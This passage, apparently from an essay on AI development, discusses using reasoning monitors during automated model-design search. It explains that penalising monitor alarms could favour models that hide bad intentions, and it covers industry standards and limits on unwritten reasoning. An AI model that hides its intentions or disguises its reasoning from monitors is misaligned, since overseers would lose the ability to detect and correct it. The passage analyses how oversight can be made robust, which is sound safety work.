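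Developers might try to fix this by lowering a design's score when a monitor raises an alarm. But the search could then favour models that hide bad intentions over models that have none. OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning process in training for a similar reason, since a model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to disguise how it reached them. It would be safer to keep the monitor out of the score and use it only to check the finished design, although repeating the search until a design passed would again create pressure to hide bad intentions.

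One company's limit also does not bind the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn, warned that other developers might go further than OpenAI and called for an industry standard with careful technical specifications. A cap on depth would be easy to specify, but a standard would also need a test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning.
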